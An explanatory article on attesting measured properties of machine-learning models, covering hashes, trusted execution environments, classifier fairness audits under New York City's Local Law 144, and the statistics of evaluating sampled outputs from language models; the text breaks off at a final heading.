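# Measuring properties of generative models for attestation, and how this differs from auditing classifiers

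## What it means to attest a property of a model

Property attestation lets the owner of a machine-learning model prove to an outsider that a measurement took place as described, without handing over the model or the data behind it. The measurement might be an accuracy score, a rate of harmful answers or the share of women in a training set. The proof is signed evidence that the outsider can check without repeating the measurement.

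Computer scientists first developed the method for classifiers, models that give each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "approve" or "deny" for an insurance claim. When the right labels are known, accuracy can be calculated by counting the correct answers. Generative models, which include image generators and the large language models behind chatbots, define a probability distribution over images or texts and return samples from it. The same question can produce a different answer each time, and a person or a program has to judge each answer. Attestation uses the same vocabulary for both kinds of model, but a generative model's score depends on more choices than a classifier's, and evidence about the score has to cover those choices.

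### Scores that outsiders cannot check

Developers usually publish test results in a model card, a short document on a model's intended use, training and performance. The developer writes the card, so readers must trust that its contents are accurate, as Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) point out in *LAMINATOR*. To check a figure, an outsider would have to repeat the test, which requires the model, the test data and the settings of the original run. Outsiders often have none of these.

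Missing settings alone are a large gap in published results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the few fields someone else would need to rerun the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's output is. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark with published results from both the developer and an outside party, developers filled in none of the basic fields, while outside parties filled in an average of 16.6%. For 98.2% of all pairs, only one party had reported anything.

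Better documentation would fix much of this without cryptography. But a complete model card can still be false, and a developer who documents every setting may have good commercial reasons not to share the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. One remedy is a trusted certifier. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, has a service that computes some metrics for models developers send it and signs the results. Duddu and colleagues object that this works only for metrics the certifier can compute, and not at all for datasets too sensitive to send. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues find similar problems with safety benchmarks, which typically neither make results verifiable nor keep the model and test questions secret.

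### Hashes, signatures and protected hardware

The prover, usually the model's developer or host, makes a claim about the model. The verifier, such as a regulator, customer or auditor, checks that claim.

The basic tool is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one byte of a model's weights changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Publishing a model's hash therefore ties the developer to that exact model while its weights stay private. Cryptographers also use commitments, which mix a random value into the calculation. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) defines a commitment as revealing nothing about the message and preventing the sender from later opening it to a different one. The random value matters when the message is short enough to guess, such as a test score.

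A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder signed exactly this message. A signature on a model card adds little if the developer holds the key, because a dishonest developer can sign a false card as easily as a true one. The signing key therefore has to be kept where the developer cannot reach it.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor, or an isolated virtual machine, whose contents the rest of the computer can neither read nor alter. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, this protection holds even when the operating system is compromised. Intel, AMD and Arm design processors with this feature, and large cloud providers rent them out.

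A TEE can also prove to a distant party which software it is running. This is remote attestation, and Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the steps for a program whose source code is public:

1. When the program loads, the TEE computes a hash of it.
2. The program runs on an input and produces an output.
3. The TEE signs a document that contains the program's hash and a hash of the input and output together. The certificate for the signing key leads back to the maker or operator of the platform.
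4. The verifier checks the signature, computes the program's hash from the public source code and compares it, then does the same for the input and output.

The verifier can also send a fresh random number at the start, which must reappear in the signed document. This stops a prover from replaying an old report (Bicakci, 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*).

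Jin and colleagues tested their version by altering a line of the program in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100 and the output in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should. The trials show that the checks work, but they do not test whether somebody could break into the TEE itself. The verifier still has to trust whoever built or runs the platform, in this case Amazon.

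The verifier also has to know what the program does. A hash of unknown code shows only that some fixed program ran. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that a TEE alone cannot convince anyone that secret, proprietary code has a desirable property.

Two terms from network security, "measurement" and "relying party", often appear in this literature. Security engineers use "measurement" to mean hashing software, but "hashing" is clearer here because this field also measures models. They also divide the verifier's job. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, a verifier appraises the evidence and a separate relying party decides what to do with the result. Papers on machine learning mostly give both jobs to the verifier.

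Besides protected hardware, the other main route to evidence is mathematical. A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement about secret data is true, for example that a hidden model gets a certain score on a given test. The verifier learns nothing else about the secret data and does not have to trust the prover's hardware.

### From software to properties

Property attestation predates its use in machine learning. In 2004 two groups criticised the computing industry's plan to use remote attestation on ordinary PCs. A chip on the motherboard would store a chain of hashes, running from the first startup code through the boot loader to the operating system, and would sign the chain on request. Poritz, Schunter and colleagues (2004), in *Property Attestation*, called this "binary attestation", because it reports the exact program files on a machine. A verifier would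 need to know the hash of every acceptable combination of software, and the machine's owner would have to reveal all the software on it. Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, added that content providers would probably accept only a few mainstream configurations, shutting out systems such as Linux, and that a routine security patch could lock users out of their own data.

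Both groups started from the observation that the verifier cares whether the machine has some property, such as keeping programs strictly separate from one another, and rarely cares which software is running. In Sadeghi and Stüble's basic scheme, a trusted third party examines a configuration and certifies that it has the property. The machine then shows that it runs a certified configuration, ideally without revealing which. The examination is the weak point of the scheme. Sadeghi and Stüble conceded that determining a platform's properties automatically was difficult, if not impossible, in practice, so someone had to determine them beforehand and everyone else had to trust the result.

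*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to models and introduced the term "ML property attestation". Draft laws in the United States and Europe called for evidence that training data represented the population, but a developer who had trained on medical records could not easily give them to a customer as proof. In one of the paper's test cases, the property was the proportion of hand X-rays in the training data that came from female patients.

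The method had two stages. The verifier first trained many models on data with different proportions, trained a classifier to infer the proportion from the first layer of a model's weights, and applied the classifier to the prover's model. This took little compute but made mistakes. If the verifier set the threshold so that few bad models passed, some honest provers would fail, but they could appeal to a slower cryptographic check. In the appeal, two independent servers each received a share of the data that looked random on its own. Together they computed the true proportion and retrained the model on the same data, so the prover could not swap datasets between the two steps.

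Unlike in the 2004 setting, many properties of a dataset or a model are numbers that a program can calculate, so nobody has to certify them beforehand. The program can run inside a TEE, which signs the result. Laminator, the system in the 2024 paper by Duddu and colleagues, does this for classifiers, and a successor, PAL*M, does it for large generative models.

### The general form

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, break such an attestation into parts. An operation takes inputs and produces outputs. The property is a meaningful relation between the operation, the inputs and the outputs. The evidence is a signature over the hashes of all three, made with a key that only the attestation mechanism can use. With H for the hash function, this comes to:

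outputs = operation(inputs)

evidence = Sign(H(operation), H(inputs), H(outputs))

The operation can be random, and Duddu and colleagues define theirs to allow this. Their definition therefore applies equally well to a classifier and to a language model that samples its answers.

A developer may want to show that model A scored 70% on test set B. Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, calls this kind of attestation a "proof of evaluation". It binds together the hashes of the model, the test data and the resulting metric.

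| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Operation | A program that puts every question in B to the model and scores the answers |
| Inputs | The weights of A and the questions in B |
| Output | 70% |
| Property | 70% is the score this program gives for A on B |
| Evidence | A signature over the hashes of the program, A, B and the score |

*AIR v1* (2026) is a draft proposal for a standard record of single model runs. It notes that existing remote attestation frameworks establish the identity of the platform and the integrity of its code, but do not tie a particular model to its inputs and outputs.

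The verifier only needs to recognise the hashes of A and B, not see A or B themselves. If the test's creators publish the hash of B, a match shows that the developer used the real test and not an easier copy. Hashes also link attestations. If a signed record of a training run gives the hash of the resulting model, and a signed evaluation gives the same hash for the model it tested, both concern the same model.

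### Three claims behind one number

Suppose test set B is named "medical safety" and the evidence for a 70% score is valid. A hospital manager who reads the result will probably believe that the test ran as described, that the score measures medical safety, and that the chatbot on the hospital's website is 70% safe in that sense. The attestation directly proves only that the test ran as described.

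Bicakci, who applies attestation to the scoring of grant proposals, makes the same distinction. A valid report certifies that the declared model and scoring rubric processed the unaltered proposal, but not that the score was fair or scientifically sound. Jin and colleagues' system shows how wide this gap can be. It proves that a guardrail, a filter that screens what an AI system receives and writes, ran before a response was sent. In their own tests, the content-safety guardrail caught 54% of unsafe messages, so a valid proof that it ran is compatible with nearly half of such messages getting through.

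Even the claim that the program ran as described depends on what the description includes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a guardrail package that shipped with most of its rules unloaded, without warning. Attesting the package alone would not have exposed the fault, so the signed record has to include the configuration in force when the program ran.

Whether a score measures the property it is named after depends on the test. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) separates the choices that go into a score. Someone draws an input x from a distribution D, the model M returns M(x), and a scoring rule φ gives the pair a label, φ(x, M(x)). If the label is yes or no, the score is its average over D. "Medical safety" names a particular D and φ, and people can reasonably dispute both. The scoring rule may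 be a human reader or another model, and two parties with the same instructions may still label some answers differently.

Couteau and colleagues show that if the prover's and verifier's scores differ by any amount on a share ρ of inputs, and by at most γ on the rest, their averages differ by at most ρ + (1 − ρ)γ. For example, if the two disagree completely on 5% of inputs and agree on the rest, an honest 70% from the prover could be anywhere from 65% to 75% under the verifier's scoring. A signature fixes which scoring rule the prover used, but doctors have to judge whether that rule measures "medical safety".

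A test result for a model may not hold for the hospital's chatbot, for two reasons. First, the chatbot may be asked different questions from those in the test. Luck and colleagues show that when the developer knew the test set in advance, a validly certified score on it need not hold on fresh questions of the same kind. Second, the chatbot may not run the tested model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* observes that someone who receives a proof that certain code is safe has no assurance that the agent they are dealing with runs that code. Showing that the chatbot runs the tested model takes separate evidence that ties the live service to that model's hash.

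So a verifier who has only a signed statement that model A scored 70% on test set B still has many questions. A more detailed signed record can resolve some of them.

- How precise is the 70%? If B is a random sample of 200 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way. With 10,000 questions it is about 1.
- How many times did the developer run the test? Evidence for one run does not rule out forty others with worse results.
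- What were the temperature and the maximum answer length? Unless the record covers them, the developer could have picked whichever values scored best.
- Did the training data for A include the questions in B, or close copies of them?
- What is in B? If its owner keeps it secret, a matching hash shows that the right file went in and nothing about whether the questions are any good.
- Does the public service run A as tested? A compressed copy of the weights has a different hash and may behave differently, and a hidden instruction or an added filter can change the answers while the weights stay the same.

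## How a classifier audit is measured and attested

To audit a classifier, an auditor needs a test set of inputs whose correct labels are known. The auditor runs the model once on each input and counts how many labels it gets right. The common metrics are all variations on this count, so two people with the same model and test set will get the same number.

### Counting labels

Let the test set hold N pairs (x, y), where x is an input, such as a loan application, and y is its correct label. M(x) is the label that model M gives to x, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly:

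accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[M(x) = y]

Robust accuracy is accuracy measured on adversarial examples, which are test inputs the auditor has changed slightly, by at most a set amount ε, to try to make the model err. A robust accuracy figure means little without ε and the attack used to find the changes, because a weak attack leaves the score high.

Fairness metrics compare groups of people. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, with 1 standing for approval:

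parity gap = |P(M(x) = 1 | group a) − P(M(x) = 1 | group b)|

This formula does not use the correct label y, so a lender can calculate the gap without knowing who would have repaid. Another metric, equal opportunity, makes the same comparison only among people whose correct label is favourable, such as applicants who would have repaid.

A model can have a small parity gap and a large equal opportunity gap. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, measured both for a model they had trained to satisfy parity between men and women on US census records. Its parity gap was 0.4 percentage points and its equal opportunity gap was 32. An attestation that a model is "fair" therefore needs to name the formula used to measure fairness.

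Suppose a test set has 400 loan applicants in each of two groups, and the model approves 240 of the first group (60%) and 208 of the second (52%). The parity gap is 8 percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates is 0.52/0.60, or 0.87. Both figures are exact for these 800 applicants.

A regulator may care more about everyone who might apply. If the 800 are a random sample of those people, the standard error of the gap is

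√(0.60 × 0.40/400 + 0.52 × 0.48/400) ≈ 0.035

The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of 8 points, or about 1 to 15 points. The corresponding interval for the ratio is about 0.77 to 0.98.

The attestation covers the 8-point gap on the fixed test set, and anyone who reruns the program on the same files will get the same result. The interval is a further inference that depends on how the 800 applicants were chosen. A signature over the test set's hash cannot show that they were chosen at random.

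### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City law requires a ratio of this kind. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless the tool has had an independent "bias audit" within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out how to calculate a group's impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scored above the median. The auditor has to calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Asian women.

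US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The loan model's 0.87 would pass, although its interval extends below 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. According to the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require employers to act on a bad result, and the department has set no standard for statistical significance.

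The city's worked examples show that a small number of applicants can change a ratio substantially. In one, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.84. The calculation leaves out another 250 applicants whose sex or race is unknown. If 22 of those were rejected Black applicants, and the White selection rate stayed the same, the ratio would drop below 0.8. In another example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.33, and a fourth would have raised it to 0.44.

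Missing data is a problem in real audits too. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. They cite an earlier study of 13 audit reports in which 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. But when they allowed for applicants of unknown race or sex in their own collection, they found that many tools could have breached the four-fifths rule. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all use software to track applicants.

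In December 2025 the State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department has since set up a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases of all kinds, as WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes.

Attestation could prove that a published ratio came from running a particular program on a particular data file. It could not supply the missing demographic data, which the city forbids auditors to infer, or make an employer publish an audit. It would be most useful where the data is sound but outsiders have reason to distrust whoever does the calculation.

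### Laminator

Laminator, which Duddu and colleagues released in 2024 and published in 2025, produces six kinds of signed attestation for a classifier, from its training data to its individual decisions.

| Attestation | What the program in the TEE does | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Calculates a statistic of the training data, such as the share of women | The statistic and the hash of the training data |
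| Training | Trains the model | Hashes of the training data, the training set-up and the finished model |
| Accuracy | Counts correct labels on a test set | The accuracy and the hashes of the model and test set |
| Fairness | Calculates the parity gap or another group metric | The gap and the hashes of the model and test set |
| Robustness | Creates adversarial examples, then measures accuracy on them | The robust accuracy and the hashes of the model and altered test set |
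| Single prediction | Runs the model on one input | Hashes of the model, input and output |

The prototype uses Intel's SGX, a type of TEE that protects part of a program's memory, known as an enclave. There are separate enclaves for handling datasets, training, calculating metrics and making predictions. In each one, a Python script called the "measurer" does the work. An accuracy attestation goes like this:

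1. Gramine, software that lets ordinary programs run inside SGX, hashes the measurer and the software libraries it uses. These hashes feed into a single hash that identifies the enclave.
2. The measurer loads the model and the test set. Laminator hashes each file as it reads it into protected memory, so the prover cannot present one file for hashing and another for the test.
3. The measurer calculates the accuracy and writes it in a short structured record, which names the model by its hash. The record stores numbers as text, so that rounding cannot make an honest result fail verification.
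4. SGX signs a report that contains the enclave's hash and the hash of the record.
5. The verifier checks the signature, looks up the enclave's hash in a list of approved measurers and confirms that this measurer may make this type of claim.

Because of the last step, a script approved for measuring accuracy cannot issue a statement about training data. This step also requires someone trustworthy to read and approve each script, but adding a new metric takes only a new Python script and an approval, with no new cryptography.

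An approved script can still contain mistakes. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can reveal about any one record. An attestation can confirm that a developer ran a differentially private training program, but a bug in that program could break the privacy guarantee.

The six attestations are more useful in combination. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and a single-prediction attestation shows that the decision came from the model with hash h. Fairness and accuracy attestations for h show how the same model performed on a test set. A training attestation links h to the hash of the training data, and a distribution attestation for that data gives the share of women in it. An outside organisation can issue a certificate for the test set, stating, for example, that the file with this hash is a recognised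 benchmark.

Duddu and colleagues timed the system on three datasets, with a smaller and a larger model for each. The models predicted whether people in census records earned more than $50,000, whether faces in small photographs belonged to people under 30, and whether film reviews were positive. They had 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters and were 78% to 86% accurate. Everything ran on an ordinary server processor.

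| Attestation | Time added | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | 36 ms to 1.1 s | 0.4% to 2.1% |
| Training | 24 ms to 1.4 s | 0.3% or less |
| Accuracy | 33 ms to 1.3 s | 0.4% or less |
| Single prediction, signed by the hardware | 29 to 127 ms | 40% to 3,955% |
| Single prediction, signed with the enclave's own key | 1 to 102 ms | 17% to 117% |

Producing the hardware signature took roughly 17 to 32 milliseconds regardless of the job. Most of the remaining overhead was hashing, which takes longer for bigger files. Neither is noticeable on a long job. Attestation added about an eighth of a second to the slowest training run, which lasted 59 hours. But a census prediction took less than a millisecond, so the signature multiplied its running time by about 40.

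To avoid this, the enclave can create its own signing key when it starts. The hardware attests that key once, and the enclave then uses it to sign predictions, either individually or in batches.

These percentages are relative to the same job run inside an enclave, so they exclude any slowdown from moving the job there. Duddu and colleagues did not time the fairness and robustness attestations. Attesting fairness should take about as long as attesting accuracy, since both take one prediction per record and a count. Robustness should take longer because the program has to search for adversarial examples, but hashing and signing should still be a small part of the total time.

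### Auditing by query alone

Laminator requires the prover's cooperation. Without that cooperation, an outsider can still send applications to a live system and record the decisions. The work this takes depends mainly on how many queries are needed to reach a verdict.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues designed an audit that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The auditor chooses the largest acceptable gap, δ, and after each query calculates

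Λ = ln(L₁ / L₀)

Here L₁ is the highest probability of the decisions seen so far under any pair of approval rates more than δ apart, and L₀ is the highest probability under any pair no more than δ apart. The auditor reports a violation when Λ reaches 2.77 and compliance when it falls to −1.56. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, the audit is inconclusive. The thresholds come from a classical test with a 5% rate of false alarms and a 20% rate of missed violations, but those rates are not guaranteed in this more complicated setting.

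The audit was tested on models that predict income, comparing men with women and setting δ at 5 points. When the true parity gap was about 17 points, the audit took around 200 queries on average and always found the violation. When the gap was about 9 points, it took around 2,400 queries, and between a quarter and a third of runs were inconclusive. Equal opportunity was even harder to audit, partly because the auditor could only use people whose correct label was favourable. With gaps of about 8 points, 70% to 80% of runs were inconclusive.

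The loan example would be difficult too, because with a tolerance of 5 points, Λ would be only about 0.4 after all 800 applicants. The auditor would need about 6,000 applicants at the same approval rates to reach 2.77. An 8-point gap measured exactly on the test set can still be weak evidence that the gap among all applicants exceeds 5 points.

Seeing the raw score behind each decision can reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. For one model with a 9-point gap, the average fell from 2,349 queries to 708. But this was a different test, because the auditor compared average scores instead of approval rates. For equal opportunity, raw scores brought no consistent benefit.

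A query audit also does not identify the model that answered. A provider who recognises the auditor's queries could answer them with a fairer model, and the result may not hold after the model is next updated.

### Fairness certificates without trusted hardware

OATH uses zero-knowledge proofs to close off this kind of substitution while keeping the model secret. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, also wanted to stop a provider from certifying a model on an unusually easy dataset. They therefore check fairness twice, once before the model goes into service and once on the decisions real customers received:

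1. **Certification.** The provider commits to a model and a dataset, then proves that the model's parity gap on that data is no larger than a public limit. The proof does not cover training, which would be far more expensive.
2. **Answering customers.** Each customer sends a query and receives a decision. Both sides sign what they send, and the customer gives the auditor a hash of the query and decision.
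3. **Audit.** The provider proves that the parity gap across all the recorded decisions is within the limit. The auditor then picks a number of records, ν, at random from each group. For each one, the provider proves that the committed model made the decision and that the record matches the customer's hash.

Spot checks are enough because a provider has to falsify many records to change the result. Shifting the measured gap by ε means falsifying at least a share ε/2 of one group's records, so the chance of catching the provider is

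P(caught) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

With 3,800 checks per group, a provider who shifts the gap by one percentage point has at most about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping detection. For a shift of a quarter of a point, the upper bound is nearly 1 in 100. The number of checks does not have to grow with the number of customers.

For logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, certification on a laptop took between 10 seconds and 3 minutes, depending on the dataset. Each customer waited about a quarter of a second, and the final audit took about 83 minutes. An earlier system, FairProof, took about four minutes per customer for a neural network with only 130 parameters, but it proved a different kind of fairness, namely that the model treats similar individuals similarly.

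The computing time rises steeply with network size. For a network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimated about 9.7 seconds of background work per query, averaged over a million queries, or roughly 112 days in total. Proving a single prediction takes nearly nine minutes for a network of this size, and the provider has to prove about 18,000 of them. Laminator added 1.3 seconds to an accuracy test of nearly 12,000 predictions by a network about a third as large, but it requires trusting Intel's hardware.

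OATH assumes that the provider, the auditor and the customers do not collude, and that the provider cannot invent customers. Every query must also include the customer's group, information that is often missing from New York's hiring audits.

### Why classifiers are easy to attest

All these methods rely on a classifier having a short list of possible answers. A loan model can approve or refuse, so a program can score it by checking whether two labels match. Local Law 144 covers only tools with a "simplified output", such as a score, tag or ranking. If the loan model wrote a letter to each applicant instead, measuring the letters' fairness would require different metrics.

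The methods also mostly rely on test sets with correct answers, which aren't always available even for classifiers. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it has to guess some of the labels in an equal opportunity test. Those guesses are at least about a definite fact, but there is often no definite fact about which reply to a request for advice is best.

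A typical classifier also gives one fixed output per input, unlike a chatbot that samples its answers, so the loan test takes only 800 runs. OATH allows for randomness, but the provider and customer have to generate the random numbers together and record them, so that the provider can later prove the same calculation.

Finally, the models are small. The largest that Duddu and colleagues timed had 14.7 million parameters, while large language models have billions. A classifier also produces its label in one run, whereas a language model normally needs a run for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a 500-token answer takes about 500 runs.

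## Measuring a model that returns samples instead of labels

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Two runs on the same question can differ from the first token, and one can end with a right answer and the other with a wrong one. A score for such a model is therefore an average over both the questions and the answers it might give to each.

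### The property and its settings

Let x be a prompt, y an answer and s(x, y) the number that the scorer gives the answer. The model's weights and settings together define p(y | x), the probability that the model returns y when given x. The property is

property = average over x of Σ p(y | x) × s(x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. If the scorer gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, the sum is the model's chance of getting that prompt right. A classifier puts all the probability on one label, and the formula then reduces to accuracy.

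Several settings affect p(y | x):

- The prompt template is the fixed wording around each question, including any worked examples.
- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the question.
- The decoding settings, such as temperature, top-p and maximum length, turn token probabilities into text. Top-p keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and discards the rest. A maximum length cuts off long answers, which may then score nothing.
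- Reasoning effort, on models that offer it, controls how much the model works through a problem before answering.

The model gives each token a raw number z, and the program makes the token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. A lower T favours the most likely tokens, and at T = 0 the program always picks the most likely one.

Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* how sampling temperature can change a score. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the test. At temperature 1, it scores 67% on average. At temperature 0, it always gives its likelier answer, so it scores 75%, the share of questions where its chance of being correct was above one half.

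Prompt templates can matter far more. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, when the program compared the probabilities of the full answers. It scored 26.5%, about what guessing would achieve, when the prompt listed lettered options and the model had to pick a letter. The lettered format is not always harder. On the more difficult ARC-Challenge, Mistral-7B scored 72.4% with letters and 50.1% with full answers.

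Published results have differed for reasons like these. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini paper gave a score of 71.8% on MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, while outside researchers reported 65.22%. CRFM also found that many developers disclosed too little about their prompts for anyone to recreate them. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face ran three versions of the MMLU test program on the same models and found that both the scores and the ranking changed.

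The property also includes the rule for combining several answers to one question. Under pass@k, a model passes a problem if any of k answers is correct. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@10 of 97%.

The claim "This model scores 70% on MMLU" is incomplete unless the attested record contains the template, the system prompt, the decoding settings and the scoring rule, either in full or as hashes that the verifier can match to known files.

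### Turning the generator back into a classifier

Multiple-choice tests offer a way to avoid random draws. The program gives the model a question and works out how probable each of the listed answers would be as a continuation. For an answer with tokens y₁ to y_L, it adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

log-likelihood = Σ log p(y_j | x, y₁, …, y_{j−1})

The answer with the highest total is treated as the model's choice. The model generates no text, and each question gets one fixed label, so everything that makes a classifier easy to attest also applies here.

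Long answers tend to have low total log-probabilities because every extra token lowers the probability, so evaluators often divide the total by the number of tokens, as *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) does. This can change which answer scores higher. Suppose one answer has two tokens with probability 0.5 each and another has four with probability 0.6 each. The short answer has the higher total (−1.39 against −2.04) but the lower average (−0.69 against −0.51).

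For tests in which the model's first token is its answer, Miller suggests using the probability of the correct token as the score, so a model that gives the right letter a probability of 0.8 earns 0.8 points. This equals the average score the model would get over endless repeated draws. The method does not work if the model reasons in writing before it answers.

Both methods need the token probabilities, which many companies do not provide to outside users. A program in a TEE that holds the weights can calculate the probabilities itself, so attestation would remove this obstacle.

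The larger drawback is that these methods do not measure what the model writes. In *Look at the Text* (2024), the chat version of Gemma-7b scored 30.2% on MMLU when graded by its first-token probabilities and 50.8% when graded by the answers it wrote out. For a version of Mistral-7b the two scores were almost the same, 53.2% and 53.6%, so no fixed correction would convert one into the other.

Picking an answer from a list can also be easier than producing one. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. It reached 83% on the two-option test TruthfulQA v2, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give about 10%. They then compared a model's multiple-choice results on hard mathematics problems with whether it could solve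 the same problems without the options. Agreement was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In most of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer.

A multiple-choice score also does not measure whether a chatbot refuses reasonable requests, insults its users or gives dangerous instructions. Measuring these behaviors requires the model to generate text, which means drawing random samples from it.

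### Two sources of error

Suppose an evaluator draws n prompts at random from a larger population and collects k answers to each. The score of answer j to prompt i has three parts:

s_ij = μ + b_i + e_ij

Here μ is the property, the average over all prompts and answers. The term b_i is how far the model's average on prompt i lies above or below μ, and e_ij is the luck of one particular draw. Call the variance of b the between-prompt variance and the average variance of e the within-prompt variance. Averaging k answers divides the within-prompt variance by k, and averaging over n prompts divides everything by n:

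variance of the score = (between-prompt variance)/n + (within-prompt variance)/(nk)

The standard error is the square root of this. Miller brought the formula from general statistics to language-model testing. It assumes that the prompts are independent, which is false when several questions in a test are about the same passage. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, he found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error.

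For example, imagine a model that answers three quarters of questions correctly 90% of the time and the other quarter correctly 10% of the time. Its overall score is 70%. The between-prompt variance is 0.12 and the within-prompt variance is 0.09. With 500 prompts, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| What the score is meant to describe | 1 answer per prompt | 10 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
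| The model on all questions of this kind | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| The model on these 500 questions | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| A deterministic classifier on 500 fixed inputs | 0 | 0 |

When the claim is only about these 500 questions, their mix of easy and hard ones is no longer a source of error, so the between-prompt term disappears and only the within-prompt term remains. A deterministic classifier's attested accuracy is exact for its test set, but an attested 70% from one run of this model has a 95% margin of error of 2.6 points, even for those same 500 questions.

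*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when there is only weak evidence that they differ in generalized accuracy.

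A common mistake is to treat all the answers as independent. With 10 answers to each of 500 prompts, this gives a standard error of 0.65 points, but the correct figure is 1.6 for a claim about new questions and 0.4 for a claim about the fixed test. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in real data in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, where they ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Intervals calculated this way were typically about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and twice as wide for the fixed set.

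Repeated answers to the same prompts do little to improve an estimate for new questions. In the example, unlimited answers to the same 500 prompts would leave a standard error of 1.5 points, while one answer to each of 5,000 different prompts would reduce it to 0.65. Zhou and colleagues calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow their intervals by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. These runs used a temperature of 0.3, and repetition could help more at higher temperatures.

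Short tests are especially noisy. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) covers nine models, each tested with 20 random seeds on sets of mathematics problems. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. One of the sets, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, for which the formula gives a standard deviation of 5.5 points if the within-prompt variance is 0.09.

The usual margin of error, 1.96 standard errors either side, is also unreliable for short tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that it is usually much too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In an extreme case, 30 correct answers out of 30 give a margin of error of zero.

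Setting the temperature to zero reduces randomness in the answers, but it measures the model at a temperature its users may never see. Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study temperature zero itself. Answers can still differ, partly because a provider's computers process requests in varying batches and rounding differs between machines. Schnabl and colleagues also saw scores differ between runs of their attested audits.

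### Publishing the best run

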